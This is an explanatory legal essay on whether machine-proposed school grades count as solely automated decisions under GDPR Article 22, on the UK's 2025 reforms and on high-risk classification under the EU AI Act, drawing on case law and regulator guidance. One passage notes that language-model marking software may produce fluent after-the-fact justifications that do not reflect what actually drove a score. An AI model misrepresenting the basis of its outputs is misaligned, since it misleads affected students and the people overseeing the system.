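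The presumption could matter outside credit, although so far its application to grading is only an analogy. A student who receives a 58 can't tell whether the teacher read the essay or just accepted the software's proposal, much as a loan applicant can't see what happened inside the bank. If courts extended the presumption to schools, the student would need to show only that the software proposed 58 and that the teacher recorded it soon afterwards. The school would then have to produce evidence of a review, such as notes on the essay.

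### When a machine sifts first

Credit scoring is fairly simple, with one score followed by one decision. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, considers processes with several stages. Human involvement can vary between stages and between outcomes, so it may be impossible to call the process as a whole either automated or not. Binns and Veale call this the problem of "locating decisions", and Davis and Schwemer take it up.

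Suppose 1,000 students enter an essay competition for a scholarship. Software scores every essay, and a panel of teachers reads the 50 with the highest scores and chooses the winners. Nobody reads the other 950 essays, so the software's score alone eliminates those students, however carefully the panel reads the shortlist.

It seems right to judge the process separately for each group. The 950 received a solely automated decision, and Article 22 applies if losing the chance of a scholarship is significant enough. The 50 received a human decision, though the software's ranking may have influenced it if the panel could see the scores.

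A school might sort marks by outcome, recording every machine mark that is a pass and sending every fail to a teacher. This resembles the European Commission's benefits example, in which only a person may reject an application, and it prevents a machine from failing students on its own. It does much less for the student with the 58, who passed but missed the higher grade. Whether that student needs a teacher depends on whether the lower grade counts as an unfavourable decision, and a school that sends only fails to teachers is assuming that it doesn't.

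Davis and Schwemer wanted to read "decision" broadly enough to include recommendations that lead to a particular result for someone. Their example is software that retrieves similar past cases for an official deciding on a welfare benefit. They acknowledge that this reading might make the word "solely" redundant. If every recommendation is itself a fully automated decision, it hardly matters what the official does afterwards.

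SCHUFA mostly avoids this by requiring that someone draw strongly on the output. A list of similar cases that the official reads and often departs from would presumably not count as the decision. The test still leaves a lot of room for argument about sifting. A low score that removes an essay from the competition is clearly decisive, but it is less clear how to treat a score that puts the essay at the bottom of a pile that the panel usually runs out of time to finish.

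### Pintarich and the mental process

Under EU law, there can be a decision even when no person has thought about the case. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), by contrast, an Australian court held that a letter from the tax office was not a decision. The letter agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, by a fixed date. The taxpayer paid, but the office later said that he still owed interest. An officer had entered information into a template, which generated the letter, but had never decided to waive the remaining interest.

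Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act without such a conclusion, so the taxpayer had no decision to rely on. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the law should not keep assuming that every decision comes from a human mind when automated systems increasingly produce them.

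Pintarich concerned an Australian tax statute, not data protection, so it doesn't answer the question in Article 22. But a teacher who clicks "confirm" on 150 marks without reading any of the essays looks a lot like the officer with the template. In the EU, that lack of thought brings the grade within Article 22. Under the majority's reasoning in Pintarich, it might mean that no decision was made at all, which would make the grade hard for a student to challenge.

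Some Australian statutes treat a computer's decision as the decision of the responsible minister or official. That makes the output legally effective and gives people a decision they can challenge, but it does not require a human to consider the case.

### A proposed mark that teachers nearly always accept

Article 22 applies only to personal data, so it matters whether a student's essay about the First World War contains personal data about the student. The CJEU considered this question for exam scripts in *Nowak* (C-434/16), decided in December 2017 under the old directive. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same open-book exam four times and wanted to see his script. The professional body refused, saying the script contained no personal data.

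In Nowak, the court held that a candidate's exam answers are personal data. They reflect the candidate's knowledge and competence, and perhaps their reasoning and judgement. They are collected to evaluate the candidate, and the result can affect the candidate's chances of entering a profession. The examiner's comments are personal data too. The ruling did not give candidates a right to correct wrong answers after the exam, since the mistakes are accurate evidence of what they knew on the day. The court's reasoning seems to apply to a comment or mark generated by software, because it also evaluates an identifiable student.

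It is harder to tell whether teachers "draw strongly" on a proposed mark if they almost always accept it. The acceptance rate can mislead, though it is the natural place to start. The invented figures below are for a school where software proposes a pass or a fail for 1,000 essays.

| Software's proposal | Essays | Proposals teachers keep | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 900 | 895 | 99.4% |
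| Fail | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 955 | 95.5% |

The finding in SCHUFA was about bad scores, which led to refusal in almost all cases. At this school a proposed fail leads to a fail only 60% of the time, so the software does not come close to determining who fails, even though the overall rate of 95.5% looks like rubber-stamping. If teachers kept 98 of the 100 proposed fails, the case would be much closer to SCHUFA.

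Even a 98% agreement rate would not prove that the teachers relied on the software. If it marks well, teachers who read every essay carefully will usually agree with it. The school could find out by having teachers mark a random sample of the proposed fails without seeing the proposals. If they fail 97 out of 100, the software has hardly changed anything. If they fail only 70, the proposals probably caused many of the other fails.

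The law may not draw this distinction. The CJEU relied on how often refusals followed low scores and did not ask what banks would have decided without the scores. A literal reading of that reasoning could cover a proposed mark that teachers accept nearly every time for good reasons. That would be odd, because a more accurate system would then be more likely to fall under the ban.

The ruling may not need to be read so literally within a single school, because the court was worried about a gap between two organisations. Boardman and Lölfing suggest that courts might treat cases without that gap differently. A school that runs its own marking system is responsible for both the proposed mark and the final grade, so a student knows whom to ask for an explanation. The gap could reappear if the school buys the software from a company that will not reveal how it works.

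The closest thing to a precedent is probably an Austrian case. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned a tool that the public employment service had developed to assess job seekers' prospects and present the result to an adviser. The Federal Administrative Court ruled on 1 September 2025 that the tool did not breach the GDPR. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the advisers had kept full authority over the decision, and PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* adds that they could override the assessment.

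A school could cite this ruling in its favour if its teachers are free to change any proposed mark. Its case would be stronger if it could show that they do change marks, because teachers might have that power and never use it. No court appears to have said what acceptance rate, if any, makes a proposed mark count as the decision.

### Whether one mark is significant enough

A machine mark can be the decision and still fall outside Article 22 if its effects on the student are too minor. Under WP251, effects are more likely to be significant if they change a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, last a long time, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Its examples include decisions about access to education, such as university admissions.

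A failed degree should therefore qualify as easily as a final grade that costs someone a university place. Failure at a public university may have a legal effect as well, for example if it ends the student's right to continue the course. (The EU's AI Act uses a different test, which looks at a system's intended purpose and not at what happened to a particular student.)

The KSV1870 case suggests that the threshold may be lower than this. The energy supplier argued that its refusal had little effect because the man found another supplier. The Datenschutzbehörde still considered the effect significant, since he had spent time and money and ended up with a worse contract. It also noted that household energy is a basic need. Having to resit an exam and pay for it again seems at least as serious.

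Coursework is a harder case. If an essay counts for 10% of a course, the difference between 58 and 61 changes the course result by only 0.3 points, which usually doesn't matter. But for a student who ends the year on 59.8, those 0.3 points are the difference between two grades. When the essay is marked, nobody knows which students will end up that close to a grade boundary.

If courts look at the effect on the particular student, as the Austrian and German courts did for credit scores, the school would find out only at the end of the year whether a teacher had needed to be involved in October. That fits poorly with the CJEU's view that the rule prohibits the decision from the start. Asking whether marks of this kind can change a grade would be more workable, but that test would cover a lot of minor coursework, and the Austrian court has rejected mere possibility as a basis for the right to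 an explanation.

A school also can't safely treat each small mark in isolation. If software marks ten pieces of coursework and a spreadsheet adds them up, the whole process behind the final grade is automated, even if no single mark would have been significant. The final grade should then count as a solely automated decision, because otherwise a school could avoid Article 22 by dividing one exam into ten short ones. A teacher who only looks at the total is unlikely to notice that the software undervalued one essay.

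Courts may be stricter where the students are children. The GDPR's preamble states that solely automated decisions with significant effects "should not concern a child". Article 22 contains no such exclusion, and WP251 does not treat the sentence as an absolute ban, but it advises organisations generally not to rely on the exceptions for children. Following that advice would leave a school with few legal ways to let software alone set a fifteen-year-old's final grade. The CJEU has not yet ruled on a machine-generated mark, and the dispute over whether people had really decided the 2020 exam results did not produce such a ruling.

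## What the person must be able to do, before a decision or after it

A school that wants to use software to grade work that counts can comply with Article 22 in two ways. It can have a teacher take part in every decision, so that no grade is solely automated. Or, if one of the exceptions applies, it can let the software record the grades and have a teacher ready to reconsider any grade a student disputes. The teacher needs much the same abilities either way. The risk in the first arrangement is that the teacher approves grades without really reviewing them. In the second, most students with a wrong grade may never dispute it.

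### A gate and a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate these roles by cause and effect. A person's role is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and corrective if the process produces decisions by default but the person can stop, change or override one. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

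One way to tell whether a teacher is a gate or a switch is to ask whether grades would still go on the record if the teacher were ill for a week. They would if the teacher is a switch, but not if the teacher is a gate. Small design details can change the teacher's role, even though the teacher might see the same screen and do the same work. The teacher is a gate if the proposed 58 waits for approval, but a switch if it goes on the record after 48 hours unless the teacher vetoes it.

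A gate can be empty because the definition requires only that the person's contribution be necessary. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine" it is, so a click on an unread essay qualifies. A switch can meanwhile do some good without touching most cases. Suppose two schools use the same software, which gets 50 of 1,000 grades wrong (the figures are invented):

- At the first school, a teacher has to approve every grade and approves them all without reading the essays. All 50 errors stand.
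- At the second, the grades take effect automatically and 40 students ask for a review. Ten of the 40 have a wrong grade. A teacher reads all 40 essays properly, corrects eight of the wrong grades and leaves the correct ones alone, so 42 errors stand.

The second school does better, although only the first can say that a teacher approved every grade. But nobody reviewed 40 of the second school's wrong grades, because those students never asked. Like a gate, a switch can also be ineffective, for instance if complaints go to an inbox that no one reads. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and can intervene in a way that substantially reduces the risks.

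One argument is that having a person correct decisions afterwards, if done well and in the way Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, may protect people better than the human approval before a decision that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require. This is a fair criticism of the wording but a less convincing one of the law in practice, because under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines (WP251), token approval already does not count. On that reading, Article 22 also requires a capable person who considers every case.

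Baum and Laux distinguish people who can intervene before an output takes effect from people who look back over past outputs and adjust the system for the future. Review on request fits neither role well. A teacher who raises a recorded grade in September changes one result after it has already had consequences, and the correction may come too late to save the student's university place.

### What counts as taking part

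WP251 requires the reviewer to have authority and competence, and to consider all the relevant data. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) sets out fuller criteria in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) does the same in its draft on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, updated on 31 March 2026. The two sets of criteria overlap a good deal, and most of them apply to essay marking with little adjustment.

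The reviewer needs authority to change the outcome. The AEPD gives the example of a prison officer who handles a parole request with a computer's prediction of reoffending in the file. The officer can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision, so involving the officer does not make the process any less automated.

The authority to override a decision may not be enough if reviewers are reluctant to use it. The AEPD warns that an organisation's investment in a system may discourage staff from questioning it, and that there may be a limit on how many outputs they can dispute. Years earlier, the UK regulator wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for an override, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A school can easily discourage overrides by accident. If its software requires a written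 reason to change a mark but not to confirm one, tired teachers will confirm many marks to avoid the extra work.

Reviewers also need more information than a name and a score. For an essay, they need at least the essay itself, the marking scheme and some knowledge of where the software tends to go wrong. The AEPD also includes any information the reviewer considers relevant that the system did not take into account. The Dutch authority, in guidance from July 2025, similarly expects reviewers to weigh relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

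Expecting the person to consider further factors makes sense for a loan, where an applicant may have just started a better job. It is odd for an exam, because many exam boards hide the candidate's name and school so that markers consider only the script. For exams, the expectation should probably be read as covering only factors that are relevant under the marking scheme. A well-made argument the software failed to detect would count, but the student's behaviour in class would not.

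A competent reviewer has to understand both the subject and the software. The AEPD gives the example of an automated diagnosis that only a health professional in the right specialty can dispute. For the software, the ICO asks for training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. An experienced history teacher who has never learned that the software undervalues essays without a conclusion meets only one of these requirements, as does an IT manager who knows the software well but could not mark the essay.

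### Thirty-six seconds an essay

A reviewer who meets every other requirement can still fail for lack of time. The AEPD gives the hypothetical example of a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. Reading them all in an eight-hour day would mean reading about 21 pages a minute, with no time for other work.

A school can do the same calculation. If a teacher confirms 300 scripts in three hours, each script gets an average of 36 seconds, including the time it takes to open the file and click. At 250 words a minute, the teacher could read at most 150 words of each script. If the scripts are 1,000-word essays, reading each one once would take four minutes, and reading all 300 would take 20 hours.

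The average time alone does not show whether each student got a real review. Thirty-six seconds is plenty for a one-line answer in a science test. The teacher may also have divided the time unevenly, spending ten seconds on each of 270 essays and four and a half minutes on each of the other 30. In that case, only 30 students got a real review, and the software in effect set the marks for the rest.

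The ICO draft says the reviewer should apply its criteria every time, and it rejects ad hoc spot checks because the unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. A good rule for choosing the 30 essays might still make the grades more accurate overall, but it would not change the legal status of the other 270 essays. Sharing the work among more teachers would solve this but take more staff time. Ten teachers working for the same three hours would have six minutes for each essay, enough to read it and think briefly about the mark.

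The timing of the review matters as well as its length. Under the ICO draft, a person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still be changed. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because the designers finished long before anyone wrote the essay being graded. Feeding data into the system does not count either, so a clerk who scans the scripts is not a reviewer.

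A teacher with authority, knowledge and time may still click "confirm" without checking the system's output. The ICO draft therefore advises organisations to keep a record of how the person was involved. In 2019 the regulator had already suggested monitoring for reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they assessed its outputs, since their decisions may count as solely automated. The second condition leaves room for a school whose teachers usually agree with good software and have notes showing that they checked.

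The draft sets a lower standard in one of its examples of sufficient involvement. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The example does not mention the manager asking the employee why. The regulator may have assumed the manager would ask, but an organisation looking for the minimum could read the example as permission not to.

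The guidance is also not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that final guidance was due that summer. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report of 13 November, the ICO (the Information Commission since 30 September) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice will follow, probably not before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, so it will carry more weight than the guidance.

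### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The best-known judgment on whether human reviewers really took part in a decision concerns drivers who could no longer work through the Uber app after the company deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber maintained that its decisions were not solely automated, because a risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after the software flagged possible fraud.

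On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this work to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports two facts that help explain the finding. Uber had had no personal contact with the drivers and had not heard them in any way. The court also had no examples or figures of cases in which the team contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and then used the conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent.

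This was one of three linked judgments against Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola. In the Ola case, drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the company allocated rides. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, notes that the appeal court upheld the drivers' appeal and overturned the lower court's finding on Uber's human reviewers. The appeal court treated the decisions as solely automated, which gave the drivers a stronger claim to information about them.

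Uber had to prove that the Kraków team did something that mattered, and it could not, so the court did not have to find that the team did nothing. A school in the same position would probably need more than a policy document requiring teachers to review every mark.

The part about conversations applies less well to grading. Someone accused of fraud may have an innocent explanation that only they can give, so a reviewer who never speaks to them is missing the most useful evidence. Someone reviewing an essay grade has the whole essay to read, so a school should be able to show that its review was real without interviewing 300 students.

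Uber's deactivations later led to a much larger penalty, a fine of €824,990,000 from the Dutch data protection authority in August 2026. The fine covered incidents between 2018 and 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence" of human intervention. This makes the case simpler than the Kraków one, where people were involved but their role was disputed.

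Uber has appealed against the fine, and there is no final ruling. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that a spokesperson told Reuters that Uber's policies include human reviews. The violations have stopped, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

### When the software may decide first

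Each of the three exceptions in Article 22(2) is difficult for a school to use.

The contract exception fits poorly because machine marking is hard to call necessary. A government could instead pass a law authorising it, which looks like the most realistic route for a national exam, but the law would have to include suitable safeguards. The third exception is explicit consent. A student who must choose between a machine-set grade and no grade has not really consented, so the school would have to offer marking by a teacher too. Some students would presumably choose the teacher, and the school would then have to run both systems.

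Article 22(4) is stricter about special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity, which automated decisions can use only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. Marking software may process such data because students write about their own illnesses and religions in essays. It is unclear whether a mark for such an essay is "based on" the sensitive parts.

Article 22(3) sets the minimum safeguards for the contract and consent exceptions. It does not specify what the intervening person must do, though a token review would defeat the purpose of the safeguards.

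Under the UK regulator's draft, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ICO, 2026), a person who intervenes after a decision needs nearly the same authority, training and information as someone involved from the start. They should see the original facts as well as the system's output, and consider any new evidence from the person affected.

The teacher reviewing the student's 58 should therefore reread the essay and consider the student's complaint that the software missed the essay's argument. Checking that the software ran correctly would not be enough. A random audit of the school's grades would not be enough either, even if it included this essay, because the student has a right to a review on request.

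The draft gives organisations up to a month to respond, with two more months for complex requests. That seems reasonable for many decisions but rather slow for a grade that a university is waiting for. A student could win a review in September, after the university had filled the place in August. A school that wants the later review to replace an earlier one should probably set itself a much shorter deadline.

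Baum and Laux warn that one person may end up as both gate and overseer, and that someone who works inside a process can lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. A teacher who confirmed the 58 on Monday is not the ideal person to hear a complaint about it on Friday, since changing the mark means admitting that the first review was poor. When the same person must fill both roles, Baum and Laux suggest having someone more independent look at wider patterns. A small school with one history teacher could ask another school to help.

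Even a different teacher may not be fully independent. Baum and Laux describe a hospital doctor who can still override a warning system but has gradually absorbed some of its patterns for judging which patients are in danger. Similarly, a teacher who has read two thousand machine-scored essays might start to notice a missing conclusion before anything else, and so uphold the 58 based on the software's criteria while sincerely believing those criteria are their own.

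The ICO draft also advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. This partly answers Huq's worry that correcting individual cases delays fixing the software. If six of the eight successful complaints in a year come from students who wrote their essays as dialogues, the school has reason to suspect that the system misgrades such essays. The school would then need to check the other dialogue essays, but a right to individual review does not require it to.

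### What a student needs to know in order to object

A student can hardly contest a mark without knowing what produced it. The CJEU dealt with this problem in a credit case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because her credit standing was supposedly too low. Dun & Bradstreet had made the assessment and gave her too little information about how it had reached the result.

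According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

The company also cannot withhold an explanation simply by invoking trade secrets. If it believes the explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not exclude access to such information as a general rule. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and ordered a credit agency to supply the information within four weeks.

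The Dutch authority's draft guidelines separate general explanations of how a process works from specific explanations of an individual decision. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* adds that explanations are meant to let people check the data and use their other rights. For the essay, a general explanation might be that the software scores argument, evidence and structure. A specific one would be that this essay lost most of its marks on structure because the software found no conclusion. Only the specific explanation gives the student something to dispute. The student could point out, for example, that the diplomat's last answer in the imaginary interrogation serves as a conclusion.

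If someone asks marking software based on a language model why an essay got 58, it will write a fluent paragraph whether or not that paragraph describes what led to the score. Under Dun & Bradstreet, the student is entitled to know the principles actually applied, and a plausible justification written afterwards may not describe them.

A better method is to change the essay and score it again. If adding a short conclusion raises the mark from 58 to 61, and correcting the spelling leaves it at 58, the school has evidence that the missing conclusion affected the mark and the spelling did not. This resembles the court's suggestion of telling people how far different data would have changed the result. The test takes little effort and doesn't require the vendor's confidential information. The software may give the same text slightly different scores, so a single test could mislead, and the school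 should repeat it a few times before telling the student anything.

### The UK changes the default

Until 5 February 2026, UK law contained the same restriction as the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they have safeguards in place. In Baum and Laux's terms, the law used to require a gate unless an exception applied, and now generally accepts a switch.

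| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone sets a grade with a significant effect | Unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the student explicitly consents | Lawful in most cases, with safeguards |
| The decision uses health data or another special category | Needs explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest | Needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest condition together with a contract or legal authority |
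| A person reconsiders the grade | On request, at least under the contract and consent exceptions | On request |
| The student gets an explanation of the result | Mainly on request | The school must provide it |

Organisations also cannot base automated decisions on "recognised legitimate interest", a list of purposes that UK law approves in advance. This is unlikely to affect many schools.

The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so the requirement that the person's part be meaningful is now in the legislation itself. A school that grades without such involvement no longer necessarily breaks the law, but it must give the student an explanation and a route to a human review. The risk is that a school wrongly believes its teachers are meaningfully involved and so never sets up these safeguards.

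The ICO says that decisions about grades may have a significant effect. Its draft also says that an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can separate the people who will experience a significant effect from those who will not. This would help with coursework, where a mark of 58 is harmless for most students but keeps a few from getting a higher grade. A school could explain every coursework mark and offer a review of each, so it would not have to predict in October which students will finish the year just short of a higher grade.

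A UK student may be better informed than before, because the draft requires organisations to explain each decision when they deliver it and to tell people how to challenge it. But when a teacher must read every essay, the school has to do the work of finding errors. That work has now moved to the students, who have to suspect a mistake before anyone looks for one.

Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* describes the reform as an attempt to balance support for innovation with protection for individuals. There is also a reasonable case for it apart from innovation. If most human checks before a decision are a formality anyway, a law that requires them mainly produces paperwork, and it may be better to admit that the software decides and have reviewers spend their time on real complaints. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful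 human involvement inconsistently. The strength of the case for the reform depends on how many people with a wrong result ask for a review, and the new rules have not been in force long enough to tell.

### The EU considers a smaller change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal kept the three exceptions but recast the right as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, organisations could also rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. That would remove the obvious objection to an exam board calling machine marking "necessary", which is that people could do the marking.

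Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the Commission justified the package by the urgency of restoring Europe's competitiveness. Business groups made a related point in June 2026 in comments on the Council's text, which the Czech industry confederation published (SPCR, 2026). The comments single out Article 22 and mention the growing use of AI in decisions. The argument is easy to understand for the Austrian energy supplier, but it is weaker for exams, where candidates wait weeks for results without much harm to competitiveness.

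Opponents see Article 22 as one of the few rules that directly address automated decisions. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, calls it one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making. An early 2026 draft from the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the Commission's change, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized the Council's overall approach, saying it would deliver less reform than the Commission had proposed and move much of what remained into explanatory passages and guidance.

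The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the GDPR amendments, including those on pseudonymised data, scientific research and data breaches, and lists none to Article 22. That suggests the governments left that article unchanged, although a summary could omit a minor rewording.

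The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late November, and negotiations cannot begin until it does, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Its groups are divided on the package as a whole. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, relying on noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while centre-left members have defended the existing ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. The Commission will also take part in the negotiations, so its version of Article 22 could still return. Until the EU adopts an amendment, the existing prohibition and its three exceptions still apply.

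## How the EU AI Act treats systems that propose grades

If a school's teachers properly review every proposed mark, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, because each grade is then a real human decision. Their review does not affect whether the EU's AI Act applies to the software.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, works much like product safety law. Apart from its bans, its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, and marking software is high-risk if its intended purpose is among the uses listed in Annex III. The provider, meaning the company that develops the software or sells it under its own name, must determine whether it is high-risk before putting it on the market. If it is, the Act requires human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it, and the school must assign people to do so.

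The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) states in paragraph 70 that a person's involvement "has no effect on the classification" because it does not change what a system is for. Under paragraph 71, a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The person's role may still help the provider show that the software performs only a minor task, such as tidying up work that someone has already finished, and some minor tasks qualify for an exemption.

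The two laws therefore sort the four arrangements for the student's essay differently, assuming that the grade counts and has a significant effect:

| Arrangement | Solely automated under Article 22? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recording | Yes | Yes |
| Teacher review | No, if the teacher really considers the essay | Yes |
| Teacher first | No | Probably, because the software still produces its own mark |
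| Review on request | Yes | Yes |

The AI Act allows high-risk systems and does not require a person to approve each grade. A school that records machine marks directly could comply with the Act if competent staff oversaw the system, but it would still break Article 22 unless one of the exceptions applied.

The guidelines are still a draft. The consultation closed in July, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported on 20 November that the European Commission had not adopted a final version. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 1 August 2027 as the deadline. Even the final version will not be binding. The Commission acknowledges in the general part of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Regulators will probably still follow the guidelines,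 and Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that they will become a benchmark.

### Grades that count and grades that don't

Point 3(b) of Annex III covers AI systems for evaluating learning outcomes in educational and vocational training institutions at all levels. The Commission reads this to include summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, but not formative evaluation, which gives students feedback while they learn.

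The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page repeats the draft's examples for schools. Software that analyses tests, quizzes and exams and proposes grades is covered if the work counts towards a final evaluation, even if the teacher is free to reject the proposed grade. A pronunciation tool that only helps students improve is not covered, nor is a language app that students choose to use by themselves and that does not lead to a recognised certificate.

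This makes coursework easier to deal with than under Article 22, where a school may not know until the end of the year which marks had a significant effect. Under the draft, intermediate grades count if the school considers them in the final evaluation, so the school knows before anyone has a mark that software marking an essay worth 10% of a course is high-risk for everyone in the class.

The Commission uses the example of a learning assistant that both gives students feedback and writes a report with grades at the end of each unit. It is high-risk because the teacher also uses the reports to decide on final grades. To keep such a tool outside the rules, a school would have to make sure that the tool's grades never influenced the final ones, which is hard once a teacher has seen them.

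A court may reject the distinction between feedback and grading. Point 3(b) expressly includes cases where someone uses the evaluated outcomes to steer a student's learning, which closely resembles formative evaluation. The Commission has a reasonable argument that the Act covers systems that affect a person's education and career, but the CJEU could read it more broadly.

The provider defines the system's intended purpose. According to Mondaq, evidence of that purpose includes the instructions for use, sales materials and technical documents. A limitation in the terms of use is not sufficient if the product's marketing promotes high-risk uses, according to Legal 500. For example, a company that advertises "marks a class set in five minutes" could not avoid high-risk classification by forbidding grading in its terms of use.

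The Act is less clear about a teacher who pastes essays into a general chatbot not sold for marking. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A school that adopted the chatbot as its official marker could therefore become responsible for testing and documenting it, which very few schools could do. It is uncertain whether one teacher's private use would also make the school responsible, and the school might never find out about that use.

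### Four exemptions, and why profiling cancels them

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, on the theory that they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system needs to meet only one of four conditions to qualify, but the Commission wants regulators to interpret all four narrowly.

| Condition | The Commission's example | What the system may not do |
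|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Calculating the weighted average of a student's grades | Score or rank the material itself |
| Improving finished human work | Checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording | Produce a materially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Flagging unusual changes in a teacher's grading | Replace or influence the teacher's assessment without proper human review |
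| Preparatory task | Indexing and translating the documents in an application | Recommend an outcome or evaluate the individual case |

The Commission rejects the argument that a system proposing a mark of 58 only prepares the teacher's decision. A preparatory system may give the teacher general information, such as the relevant part of the marking scheme, but a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a decisive role in the assessment. The other exemptions do not apply either, because a mark is a score and the teacher has not yet assessed anything that the software could improve or compare.

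The vendor has a better case when the teacher marks first, because there is a completed human assessment. But the exemption for detecting patterns only allows the system to compare that assessment with earlier decisions, not to infer criteria from them and propose a new assessment. Software that reads the essay and gives it its own mark of 58 therefore seems to do too much. A system could qualify if it only detected that the teacher's marks had dropped by eight points since last term, and a person then investigated the reason and decided whether to change any grades.

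The weighted-average calculator shows that an exempt system can still be involved in a solely automated decision. In the Commission's example, the teacher uses the average to inform the final evaluation. If the school instead sent the average straight to students' records, Article 22 could apply to the result even though the calculator is not high-risk. (An ordinary spreadsheet formula is probably not an AI system in the first place.)

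Splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts does not exempt it from the high-risk rules. If one module scores the essay, another averages the scores and a third turns the average into a grade, the Commission treats them as a single system when their combined output materially influences the decision. The averaging module would then lose its exemption.

A system that profiles people cannot use any of the exemptions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which the Commission interprets as requiring some prediction, assessment or judgement about a person, so merely sorting people by age does not necessarily count as profiling. A provider cannot gain an exemption by arguing that its profiling is harmless, presumably because an evaluation of a person is the sort of output that influences a decision about them.

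Marking an essay looks like profiling under this definition, because the essay is the student's personal data and the software uses it to judge the student's knowledge and ability. The Commission expects that education systems will often perform profiling, and says that those covered by point 3 "should always be classified as high-risk", whether or not they meet one of the four conditions. Read literally, that would include the calculator the Commission gives as an example, so the Commission presumably means only systems that profile.

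The draft is also hard to apply to the tool that checks teachers' grading. In a recruitment example, the Commission says software that finds deviations in hiring decisions loses its exemption because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A tool that shows a head teacher when one history teacher has become unusually harsh comes close to this. The Commission apparently distinguishes checking decisions from evaluating the person who made them. A school that wants to keep the exemption should therefore use the tool to correct grades and keep its results out of teachers' appraisals.

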